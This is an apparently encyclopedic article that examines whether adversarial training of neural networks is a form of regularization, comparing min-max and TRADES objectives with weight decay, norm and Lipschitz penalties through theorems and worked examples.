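# Is adversarial training of deep networks just regularization?

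## Adversarial training and the meanings of "regularization"

Adversarial training trains neural networks to withstand small changes to their inputs that are chosen to cause errors. It grew out of work on image classifiers. Researchers had found that a network with human-level accuracy on ordinary test images could misclassify nearly all of them when someone searched for the right small changes, which were often too faint for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In the textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) reproduce a famous example in which a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a faint pattern is added.

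Regularization is a much older idea than adversarial training. In its narrowest sense, it means adding a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the model's weights, which pushes training toward small weights. Researchers often describe adversarial training as a kind of regularization, and for linear models an exact formula involving a norm of the weights supports this description. For deep networks, the claim that adversarial training is regularization can be true, false or empty, depending on what "regularization" means and how strong an equivalence "is" implies.

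### Training against the worst case

Ordinary supervised training starts from pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct label, and searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. For classification the loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network $f_\theta$ gives to the correct class. The average over unaltered inputs is the clean loss. Adversarial training swaps each example's loss for the largest loss within an attacker's reach:

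$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum represents an attacker who may add any perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who picks weights that keep the loss low under that attack. The objective is therefore called the min-max objective, and its value for a given network is the robust loss.

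The attack is defined partly by the norm that measures $\delta$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a common choice for images, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. A standard setting on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

Nobody has a usable formula for the inner maximum of a deep network, so trainers search for it, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point inside the allowed region. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights fixed, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the region if it has left. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used ten such steps of size 2/255. The trainer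 then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs and repeats the search on the next batch.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so the loss that training minimizes is a lower bound on the robust loss. Theorems about the exact maximum may not apply to PGD, and vice versa.

### The TRADES objective

The main alternative to the min-max objective came from a way of counting errors. An attacker can force a mistake on two kinds of input: those that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and those that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of correctly classified but vulnerable inputs the boundary error. The robust error is then exactly the clean error plus the boundary error. Error counts give gradient descent nothing to work with, so Zhang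 and colleagues replaced them with smooth upper bounds and arrived at TRADES. In the form that Dong and colleagues use, it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability vectors agree and positive otherwise. The clean loss trains the network to predict the labels. The added term penalizes any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. PGD can be used for this inner maximum too, but the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the input, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the unperturbed input.

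The coefficient $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the paper) sets the trade-off between the two aims. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the same change raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. A regularization coefficient usually behaves this way, and TRADES has the outward form of a regularized objective. The min-max objective has neither a separate penalty nor a coefficient.

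### Robust loss as clean loss plus an excess

It takes one line of algebra to supply the missing penalty. For any example,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) \;=\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + R(x,y,\theta),$$

where $R$ is whatever remains after subtracting the clean loss from the robust loss. Dong and colleagues rewrite PGD training in this way to set it beside TRADES. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, treat the average of $R$ as a risk in its own right and put a weight on it; a weight of one gives back the min-max objective. A plain name for $R$ is the adversarial excess. It is never negative, because the attacker always has the option of changing nothing.

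Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the worst perturbation within the budget lowers this to 0.3. Under cross-entropy with natural logarithms, the clean loss is 0.11, the robust loss is 1.20 and the excess is 1.10. The excess is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, here $\log 3$.

So the robust loss equals the clean loss plus a nonnegative penalty for every network, loss and perturbation budget. This identity alone doesn't settle whether adversarial training is just regularization, because any objective can be written as the clean loss plus a remainder. For example, the loss on shuffled labels equals the loss on the true labels plus a remainder, but nobody would call training on shuffled labels a regularized form of training on the true ones. The fact that the penalty is never negative is slightly more informative, but it holds for every worst-case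 objective.

A claim worth testing has to describe the excess in terms of something that one could compute or study without first solving the attacker's problem, such as a norm of the weights, the size of a gradient, or the length of the decision boundary. The identity then serves to separate the excess from the clean loss. Dong and colleagues, for instance, used it to measure how strongly the excess influences the weights relative to the clean loss. During the first thousand training iterations, this ratio was consistently higher for PGD training than for TRADES.

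### Four things that "regularization" can mean

The simplest candidate is a parameter penalty, a term that depends only on the weights and not on the data. Weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$, is the standard example.

A data-dependent penalty also depends on the inputs. One example is the squared norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, averaged over the training set. It penalizes sensitivity to input changes near the data but not elsewhere. Several of the theorems about adversarial training concern such penalties. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a theorem of this kind for PGD-based training with a particular loss on the network's raw outputs. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) studies another data-dependent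 penalty, which for a two-class problem is a nonlocal version of the length of the decision boundary.

On another reading, adversarial training changes the loss or the data rather than adding anything. Practitioners have long trained networks on rotated and distorted copies of images, and adversarial training uses copies chosen to raise the error. For this reason, the taxonomy *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017), which shares its title with the textbook chapter, classes training on adversarial examples as a transformation of the training data. The perturbed copies change whenever the weights change, however, so they do not form a fixed new dataset. Suggala and colleagues point out that the changed loss treats the correct label as constant throughout the allowed region, so it penalizes a classifier for changing its answer even where the true answer changes.

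Whether an objective controls capacity depends on its effect rather than its form, since an explicit penalty can leave capacity almost unchanged and an objective without one can restrict it severely. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, describe regularization as shrinking the set of functions that training can reach. This narrows the gap between training and test error but adds bias. In the extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same answer has no gap and is useless. Wen and colleagues note that an explicit penalty makes it clear what is being discouraged, but it was unclear to them how training on adversarial examples regularizes, or why what looks like extra data should worsen performance on clean data.

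### Definitions by purpose

General definitions of regularization do not distinguish among these senses, because they classify techniques by purpose. Goodfellow and colleagues define regularization as any change to a learning algorithm that is meant to lower its generalization error but not its training error. Kukačka and colleagues find this slightly too narrow, since some accepted regularizers also lower training error, as weight decay did in the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. They define regularization as "any supplementary technique that aims at making the model generalize better".

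Whether adversarial training fits these definitions depends on which error one measures. The early evidence was about clean test error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reported that training with single-step attacks lowered one network's clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and called the method an effective regularizer. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss adversarial training in their chapter because it can reduce error on the original test set.

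Adversarial training does not always improve clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 95.3% clean accuracy and training on the min-max objective reached 85.5%. This drop of about ten points makes it hard to call adversarial training a regularizer if regularizers are judged by clean test error.

If we measure robust error, meaning error under attack, adversarial training fits the broad definition of regularization but not the textbook one, which excludes methods meant to reduce training error. The min-max objective is then the training error itself, so minimizing it is ordinary fitting. On this view, a regularizer for adversarial training would be something added to it, such as weight decay or early stopping.

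### Whether the penalty uses the label

Kukačka and colleagues also offer a stricter criterion, based on the form of a term. They split a training loss into an error function, which compares predictions with the correct labels, and a regularization term, which may depend on anything except the labels. One can therefore compute a regularization term on unlabelled data.

By this criterion the TRADES penalty is a regularization term. It compares the network's predictions with and without an attack, so it can use unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The excess in PGD training is not a regularization term, because the direction of the attack depends on the label.

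The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose there are two classes, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.9 on the clean input, and an attacker can move that probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.95 within the budget. If the correct label is A, the attacker lowers the probability to 0.3 and the excess is 1.10. If the correct label is B, the attacker raises it to 0.95 and the excess is 0.69. The TRADES penalty is 0.79 in both cases.

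This distinction is real but not deep. When the network is confident and correct, its clean prediction is close to the label, so the two penalties are nearly the same. They differ more on examples that the network is unsure about or gets wrong, and most on random labels, which Dong and colleagues found that TRADES can fit and PGD training cannot. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) bounds the gap for predicting a continuous quantity. Under absolute error, the risk against an attacker who knows the outcome is at most the risk against one who does not, plus the average size of the noise in the outcomes. When the data have almost no noise, protection against the less informed attacker is therefore nearly enough to protect against the other. A trainer can also remove the true label from PGD training by attacking the network's predicted label instead, a variant that Goodfellow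 and colleagues describe as virtual adversarial examples.

Researchers don't apply the criterion consistently either. In their table of defenses, Zhang and colleagues list min-max training as "robust optimization" and TRADES as "regularization", but they also list as "regularization" an older method whose added term compares the prediction on the attacked input with the true label. Kukačka and colleagues depart from their own rule for convenience. They list penalties on the gradient of the loss among the regularization terms, while noting that such penalties use the label and strictly belong with the error function. In the same table they mark these penalties as equivalent to adversarial training, which they had classified under data.

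### Five strengths of equivalence

That table entry doesn't indicate what "equivalent" means, and the theoretical literature uses the word for relations of very different strength. The following scale covers any claim that adversarial training is some form of regularization.

1. **Equal objectives.** The two objectives have the same value for every network in the class, at every setting of the weights. A trainer could swap one for the other and nothing would change.

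2. **Equal minimizers.** The objectives differ, but the same weights are best for both. Goodfellow and colleagues give a familiar case: a penalty on the norm of the weights and a hard limit on that norm pick out the same solution, once the penalty's coefficient matches the limit. They also warn that in neural networks the penalty can trap training in poor solutions full of inactive units, where the hard limit often works better. Sharing a best solution does not guarantee that training will find it both ways.

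3. **Agreement to leading order in ε.** The gap between the objectives shrinks faster than the budget does. For a smooth loss, the excess is $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_*$ plus terms of order $\varepsilon^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, the one that gives the largest change of a linear function under a unit perturbation. Whether 8/255 is small enough for the remaining terms to be negligible is a question about the particular network.

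4. **Upper bound.** The excess never exceeds the penalty. Suggala and colleagues prove for the logistic loss that the average excess is at most $\varepsilon$ times the average, over the data, of the steepest gradient (in the dual norm) within each input's allowed region. Pushing the bound down limits the excess, but a large bound proves nothing. If a classifier is already right by a wide margin even under attack, doubling its scores doubles the bound and makes the excess smaller.

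5. **Similar trained networks.** Experiments with the two objectives produce networks that look and perform alike, with or without a theorem to explain why.

Equal objectives, the first relation on the scale, imply the next three and, apart from the randomness of training, the last one too. The other relations are only loosely ordered. Two objectives may share a minimizer but differ at first order in $\varepsilon$ everywhere else, and objectives with no proven relation can produce similar networks.

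A single paper can also show an exact equality in some cases and only an experimental similarity in others. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer through a regularized objective that matches the original min-max objective only for some losses. Its experiments use cross-entropy, for which the two objectives don't match, but the results are still very similar to those of adversarial training.

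## Penalties on weight norms and Lipschitz constants

The idea that adversarial training is regularization starts from linear models, where the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Two obvious ways to extend it to deep networks are to penalize the size of the network's weights or to penalize its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs.

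### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ predicts the label $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. Its margin on an example is $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the attacker does the most damage by moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. Coordinate $j$ then costs the classifier $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and all of them together cost $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For any other norm, the dual norm takes the place of $\ell_1$:

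$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)\;=\;m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

The drop in margin is the same at every input, so for any loss $\phi$ that falls as the margin grows, the robust loss is exactly the average of $\phi(m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*)$ over the training examples.

If $w=(3,-4)$ and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is $\varepsilon=0.1$, every margin drops by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.1 \times 7 = 0.7$. How much this increases the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, depends on the original margin.

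| Clean margin | Clean loss | Robust loss | Adversarial excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.241 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.103 | 0.410 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.703 | 0.697 |

An ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty with coefficient 0.1 would add 0.7 in every row. Adversarial training adds nearly that much for an example the classifier gets badly wrong and almost nothing for one it gets right by a wide margin. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* drew this distinction in 2014, noting that the norm is inside the loss, so the penalty can shrink once the model is confident enough.

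The absolute slope of the logistic loss at a given margin is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Because the loss is convex, the excess is at least $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ times this probability on the clean input, and at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ times this probability under attack. In the second row these bounds are 0.083 and 0.150. So even for a linear classifier, the excess is a data-dependent penalty, the weight norm multiplied by a measure of how badly the classifier fits the data, and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ alone is only an upper bound.

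### When the penalty is exactly a norm

The slope would have to be constant for the norm to come out of the loss intact. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, comes close: it is a straight line for margins below 1 and zero above. Support vector machines (SVMs) minimize this loss plus a norm penalty, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that the penalty has an exact interpretation as protection against an attack. Their attacker has one budget $c$ for the whole training set and may divide it among the examples at will. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then

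$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big)\;=\;c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_i\max(0,\,1-m_i).$$

The proof uses the fact that every classifier the trainer could pick gets at least one example wrong. That example lies on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so an attacker who uses the whole budget $c$ on it raises the total loss by $c\|w\|_*$. Splitting the budget among several examples can't raise the total more, because each example's loss rises by at most its share of the budget times $\|w\|_*$, and the shares add up to $c$. The largest possible increase is therefore $c\|w\|_*$ for every $w$ and $b$, so the two objectives are the same function.

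In ordinary adversarial training, each example has its own budget instead of sharing one. Suppose $w$ is again $(3,-4)$ and three examples have margins 3, 1.2 and −1. With a budget of 0.1 per example, the hinge losses rise by 0, 0.5 and 0.7, or 1.2 in total. An attacker with a shared budget of 0.3 would use all of it on the third example and raise the loss by $0.3\times 7 = 2.1$. Separate budgets raise the loss less because the first example's budget and part of the second's have no effect on it.

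Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget because they considered the separate budgets used in earlier work on robust classification too pessimistic, since every example could then suffer its worst disturbance at once. They mainly wanted to explain why norm-regularized SVMs do well on new data, and they did so by treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. Their result proves that regularization is equivalent to training against an attacker with a shared budget. It is often cited as proof that adversarial training equals regularization, but in adversarial training each example has its own budget.

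### Linear regression

With squared error, separate budgets lead to a simple formula. Let $e_i=y_i-w\cdot x_i$ be the error on example $i$. The attacker can push the prediction away from the target by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, whichever side it is on, so the robust loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|e_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2\;=\;\frac1n\sum_i e_i^2\;+\;2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_i|e_i|\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

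Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues start from this formula in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* and compare its solutions with those of ridge regression and the lasso. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the mean squared error, while the lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero. The last term of the expansion is a ridge penalty when the attack uses the $\ell_2$ norm. The middle term matches neither penalty because it multiplies the weight norm by the average size of the errors.

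A single training example shows the effect of the middle term. Let $x=(3,4)$ and $y=5$, with an $\ell_2$ attack. Only weights along $x$ are useful, so write $w=t\,(0.6,0.8)$, which has norm $t$ and predicts $5t$. For $t$ between 0 and 1, the quantity inside the square is $5-5t+\varepsilon t$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 5, this quantity decreases until $t=1$, so adversarial training fits the example perfectly. If $\varepsilon$ is above 5, the best choice is $t=0$. Ridge regression gives $t=25/(25+\lambda)$, which is strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive $\lambda$.

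Ribeiro and colleagues prove that both extremes occur in general. When a model has more weights than training examples and the examples are linearly independent, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. The one with the smallest dual norm minimizes the robust loss exactly when $\varepsilon$ is at or below a threshold computable from the data. Ridge regression and the lasso reach such a solution only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, adversarial training switched quite abruptly to a perfect fit of the training data as the budget shrank, while the other two methods approached one gradually. At the other end, the all-zero solution is optimal once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$, where $X$ holds the inputs as rows, $y$ holds the targets and the norm in the numerator is the attacker's.

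Between the extremes, the methods can coincide. Suppose all targets are positive, the inputs average to zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target in size. Every error is then positive, and the errors average to the mean target, which doesn't depend on $w$, so the middle term becomes a constant times the weight norm. Ribeiro and colleagues show that a solution of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training is then also a lasso solution for some $\lambda$, though they have no closed formula for converting one coefficient into the other. A similar argument links $\ell_2$ training to ridge regression. On a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, they found that $\ell_\infty$ training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights as the penalty strength varied.

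Without such conditions, the coefficient depends on the fit. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies $\ell_2$ adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of updating weights on a few examples at a time, with Gaussian data. For zero-mean Gaussian inputs and a linear target with Gaussian noise, the errors are Gaussian too. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, their average size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the expected robust loss becomes

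$$\sigma^2\;+\;2\varepsilon\|w\|_2\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

Let $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\|w\|_2=1$. The excess is 0.170 for a model with $\sigma=1$ and 0.026 for a model with $\sigma=0.1$. A penalty on $\|w\|_2$ would be the same for both models.

Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the condition for a ridge regression solution, with a coefficient that depends on the ratio $\|w\|_2/\sigma$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the coefficient is about 0.083 when the ratio is 1 and 0.01 when the ratio is 10. Sabelli identifies this ratio as the key quantity during training and shows that when the process converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. Adversarial training and ridge regression can therefore share a minimizer here, but finding the right ridge coefficient requires first finding the solution. The two methods also approach the solution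 differently. On noiseless data, some constant learning rates bring ordinary least squares steadily closer to its solution, but Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this for the adversarial version.

A self-adjusting coefficient can be useful because practitioners rarely know how much noise their data contains. The lasso needs a $\lambda$ matched to the noise level, but Ribeiro and colleagues show that for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, the budget with the best guarantees on prediction error does not depend on it.

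### Kernel models and perturbed features

Kernel methods are the nonlinear models closest to linear ones. They map each input $x$ to a feature vector $\phi(x)$, often of infinite dimension, and fit a linear function of the features. The model is nonlinear in $x$, but it still has a natural norm, $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$, the length of its weight vector in feature space.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb the feature vector instead of the input. The linear argument then applies unchanged, and the worst squared error on an example is exactly $(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H})^2$. They minimize the average of this error with a series of ridge regressions, recomputing the ridge coefficient and each example's weight from the current errors after each one. In their experiments, a default value of $\varepsilon$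 often did about as well as a ridge coefficient chosen by cross-validation.

The result is weaker for an attacker who can change only the input. Most directions in feature space correspond to no input, so an attacker who can change the features directly has many more options. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, every feature vector has length 1 and any two are less than $\sqrt2$ apart, however different the inputs are, but the feature attacker can leave this set. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the feature-space loss is an upper bound on the loss under input perturbations that move the features by at most $\varepsilon$. Computing the exact input attack is still intractable in general, even though the model is linear in its features.

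Xu and colleagues had found a similar limit for the hinge loss when the training examples share a perturbation budget. Their equality between the worst-case and penalized objectives extends to feature space as long as no classifier separates the training data there. A Gaussian kernel always makes the data separable, so with that kernel the penalized objective is only guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case objective.

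### Why a function of the weights is not enough

For a linear model, the data affect the excess only through the loss, because the model's output changes by the same amount at every input. In a network with nonlinear units, the data also affect the size of the output change.

A penalty that depends only on a network's parameters cannot always match the excess of adversarial loss over ordinary loss, because that excess also depends on the data. One example is a single rectified linear unit, $f(x)=\max(x,0)$, with an attacker who can move the input by at most $\varepsilon=0.5$. At $x=-1$ the attacker can reach any point between −1.5 and −0.5, where the output is always 0. At $x=1$ the attacker can change the output by up to 0.5. The excess is therefore zero for a training set concentrated at −1 and generally positive for one concentrated at 1, but the penalty is the same for both.

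Another problem with weight norms is that they can change while the network's function stays the same. In the two-layer network $a\max(wx,0)$ with $a=w=1$, multiplying $w$ by 10 and $a$ by 1/10 leaves the function unchanged, so the robust loss is also unchanged on every dataset and at every budget. But the sum of the squared weights rises from 2 to 100.01, so the excess can't be a function of that sum.

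The rescaling problem is the less serious of the two. Among rescaled copies of this network, the weight decay penalty is smallest for the one with $|a|=|w|$, where the sum of squares is $2|aw|$. This value depends only on the function, since $|aw|$ is the magnitude of the slope on the active side of the unit. Deeper networks also have penalties that rescaling doesn't change, such as the product of the layers' norms. The more serious problem is that all of these penalties have the same value whether the data lie at −1 or at 1.

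### Adversarial training compared with weight decay

These arguments show that the two objectives differ, but networks trained in the two ways might still behave alike. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, compared the methods and argued that they act on the loss differently. For a linear classifier and an $\ell_2$ attack, the clean margin is $\|w\|_2$ times the distance from the input to the decision boundary, counted as negative if the input is misclassified. Weight decay rescales the loss by shrinking $\|w\|_2$, while adversarial training shifts the data, which subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the distance.

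Weight decay affects a linear classifier's decision boundary during training. Shrinking the weights afterwards doesn't change the boundary, because $w$ and $w/10$ give the same one if $b$ is also divided by 10. During training, small weights keep most examples on the nearly straight part of the logistic loss, where they all influence the solution about equally. The result resembles a classifier built from the average image of each class.

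Galloway and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They took their baseline from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

| Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without a defense | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
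| ℓ2 weight decay, λ = 0.05, starting from class averages | 4% | 59% |
| ℓ1 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

At equal strength, $\ell_1$ decay protected better against this attack than $\ell_2$ decay, as expected from the dual norm. With a very strong $\ell_1$ penalty of $\lambda=32$, the error under attack fell to 25%, lower than with adversarial training. The right kind of weight penalty can therefore match adversarial training for a linear model and this one attack.

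The ranking changed under another attack, which set a few chosen pixels to full brightness. The adversarially trained models soon did no better than chance, while the model with $\ell_2$ weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. The dual norm helps explain this too, because an attacker who can make large changes to a few pixels does damage in proportion to the largest weights. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks limits the sum of the absolute weights, and Galloway and colleagues observed that it left few nonzero weights and then changed those a lot.

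They also disputed the idea that the adversarial penalty fades as the model improves. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, the penalty did not fade. Training stayed mostly on the linear part of the loss, where the penalty behaves like an added $\ell_1$ term. The formula is compatible with both accounts. The penalty fades only for examples whose margins are well above $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and few examples can have such margins when an image has hundreds of pixels and each can change by a quarter of the brightness range.

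Galloway and colleagues concluded that weight decay is sounder than adversarial training, but their evidence comes mostly from the linear model. On CIFAR-10 they applied both methods to a small network and compared it with a large adversarially trained network. The small network had 0.4% as many parameters. Adding weight decay to it usually raised its accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points under PGD attacks with budgets below 16/255. The large network did better against small $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the small one overtook it only beyond 40/255. When they randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values, the small network was 63.1% accurate and the large one 31.7%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay because the two networks also differ in size and design. However, the gain from adding weight decay to adversarial training suggests that the methods are not substitutes.

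### Lipschitz constants as upper bounds

A Lipschitz constant describes the network's function rather than its weights, so it avoids the rescaling problem. For any network whose loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ as a function of the input, with the label held fixed, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by at most $\varepsilon L$, so the adversarial excess is also at most $\varepsilon L$.

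Computing $L$ is NP-hard for neural networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A common substitute is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the network's $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant. The spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. The bound holds because each layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, and rectified linear units never increase distances.

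The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. The function $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, and a network can compute it as $\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$. Each of the two layers has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. A stack of ten such blocks still computes $|x|$, but its product is 1,024. The bound assumes that every layer stretches the same signal as much as it can, but the second layer of each block never receives the signals it stretches most.

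For at least some losses, the Lipschitz penalty equals the most that a certain kind of attack can add to the expected loss. In distributionally robust optimization, the attacker replaces the whole data distribution with another one nearby. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one into the other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), gives a short proof that the worst expected loss within distance $r$ is at most the clean loss plus $rL$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input. The worst expected loss equals this bound if the loss is convex in the input and the attacker may move data anywhere in the space.

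Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, extend the result to losses that are not convex. The penalized loss is then the worst-case loss plus a slack $\Delta\ge 0$, and they bound the slack by

$$\Delta\;\le\; rL-\Big[\,rL_{\rm co}-\mathbb E\big(\ell-\ell_{\rm co}\big)\Big]_+ .$$

Here $\ell_{\rm co}$ is the convex envelope of the loss (the largest convex function that never exceeds the loss), $L_{\rm co}$ is the envelope's Lipschitz constant, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. If the loss is convex, the envelope equals the loss and the bound is zero.

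For example, take $f(x)=\min(|x|,1)$ as the loss, with all the data at 0 and $r=3$. The clean loss is 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, so the penalized value is 3. The true worst case is 1, the maximum of the loss, so the slack is 2. The convex envelope of this function is the constant 0, so the formula bounds the slack by 3. If all the data were at $x=1$ instead, the slack would reach that bound, because the penalized value would be 4 and the worst case would still be 1. Cranko and colleagues prove that for a broad class of losses, some data distribution always attains the bound.

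The loss of a deep network is generally not convex in its input, because the network's output can curve both upward and downward, so the theorem gives an upper bound but not equality. Even for a convex loss, equality can fail when the inputs are restricted. Pixel values, for example, lie in a fixed range, but the proof of equality on the whole space requires an attacker who can move inputs outside any such range.

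### Fixed budgets and average budgets

Ordinary adversarial training lies below even the distributional worst case. If every input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the average distance is at most $\varepsilon$ too, so the distributional attacker can copy anything that the ordinary attacker does. The reverse is false, since an attacker with an average budget can leave most inputs alone and move a few of them a long way. The results form a chain:

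$$\text{robust loss at }\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{distributional worst case at }r=\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{clean loss}+\varepsilon L .$$

The linear classifier with $w=(3,-4)$ shows how wide the first gap can be. Its logistic loss is convex in the input with $L=7$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so on an unbounded space the second relation is an equality, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ both of its sides exceed the clean loss by 0.7. If every training example has margin 10, ordinary adversarial training adds about 0.00005 to the clean loss. The distributional attacker can add nearly 0.7 by moving one example in a thousand by a distance of 100. This lowers that example's margin from 10 to −690 and raises its loss to 690, which adds about 0.69 to the average. No image can change by that much. The equality between Lipschitz penalties and robustness therefore depends on perturbations that adversarial training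 rules out.

The gaps are sometimes smaller. Cranko and colleagues generated 100 random Gaussian-kernel classifiers from MNIST images and found that the robust loss, estimated with PGD, was close to the Lipschitz-penalized loss. But these classifiers had random coefficients, whereas a trained model can have an unusually low slope around its training data and a high slope elsewhere, a combination that adversarial training rewards.

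### What adversarial training does to a network's norm

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this combination in trained networks. They treat a convolutional network, up to a smoothing of its rectified linear units, as a member of a function space with a kernel norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$. This norm is an upper bound on the network's $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant. Nobody can compute the norm for a deep network, but one can estimate bounds on it. The largest output change that an adversarial perturbation of size 1 can cause and the largest input gradient are both lower bounds, and an increasing function of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound.

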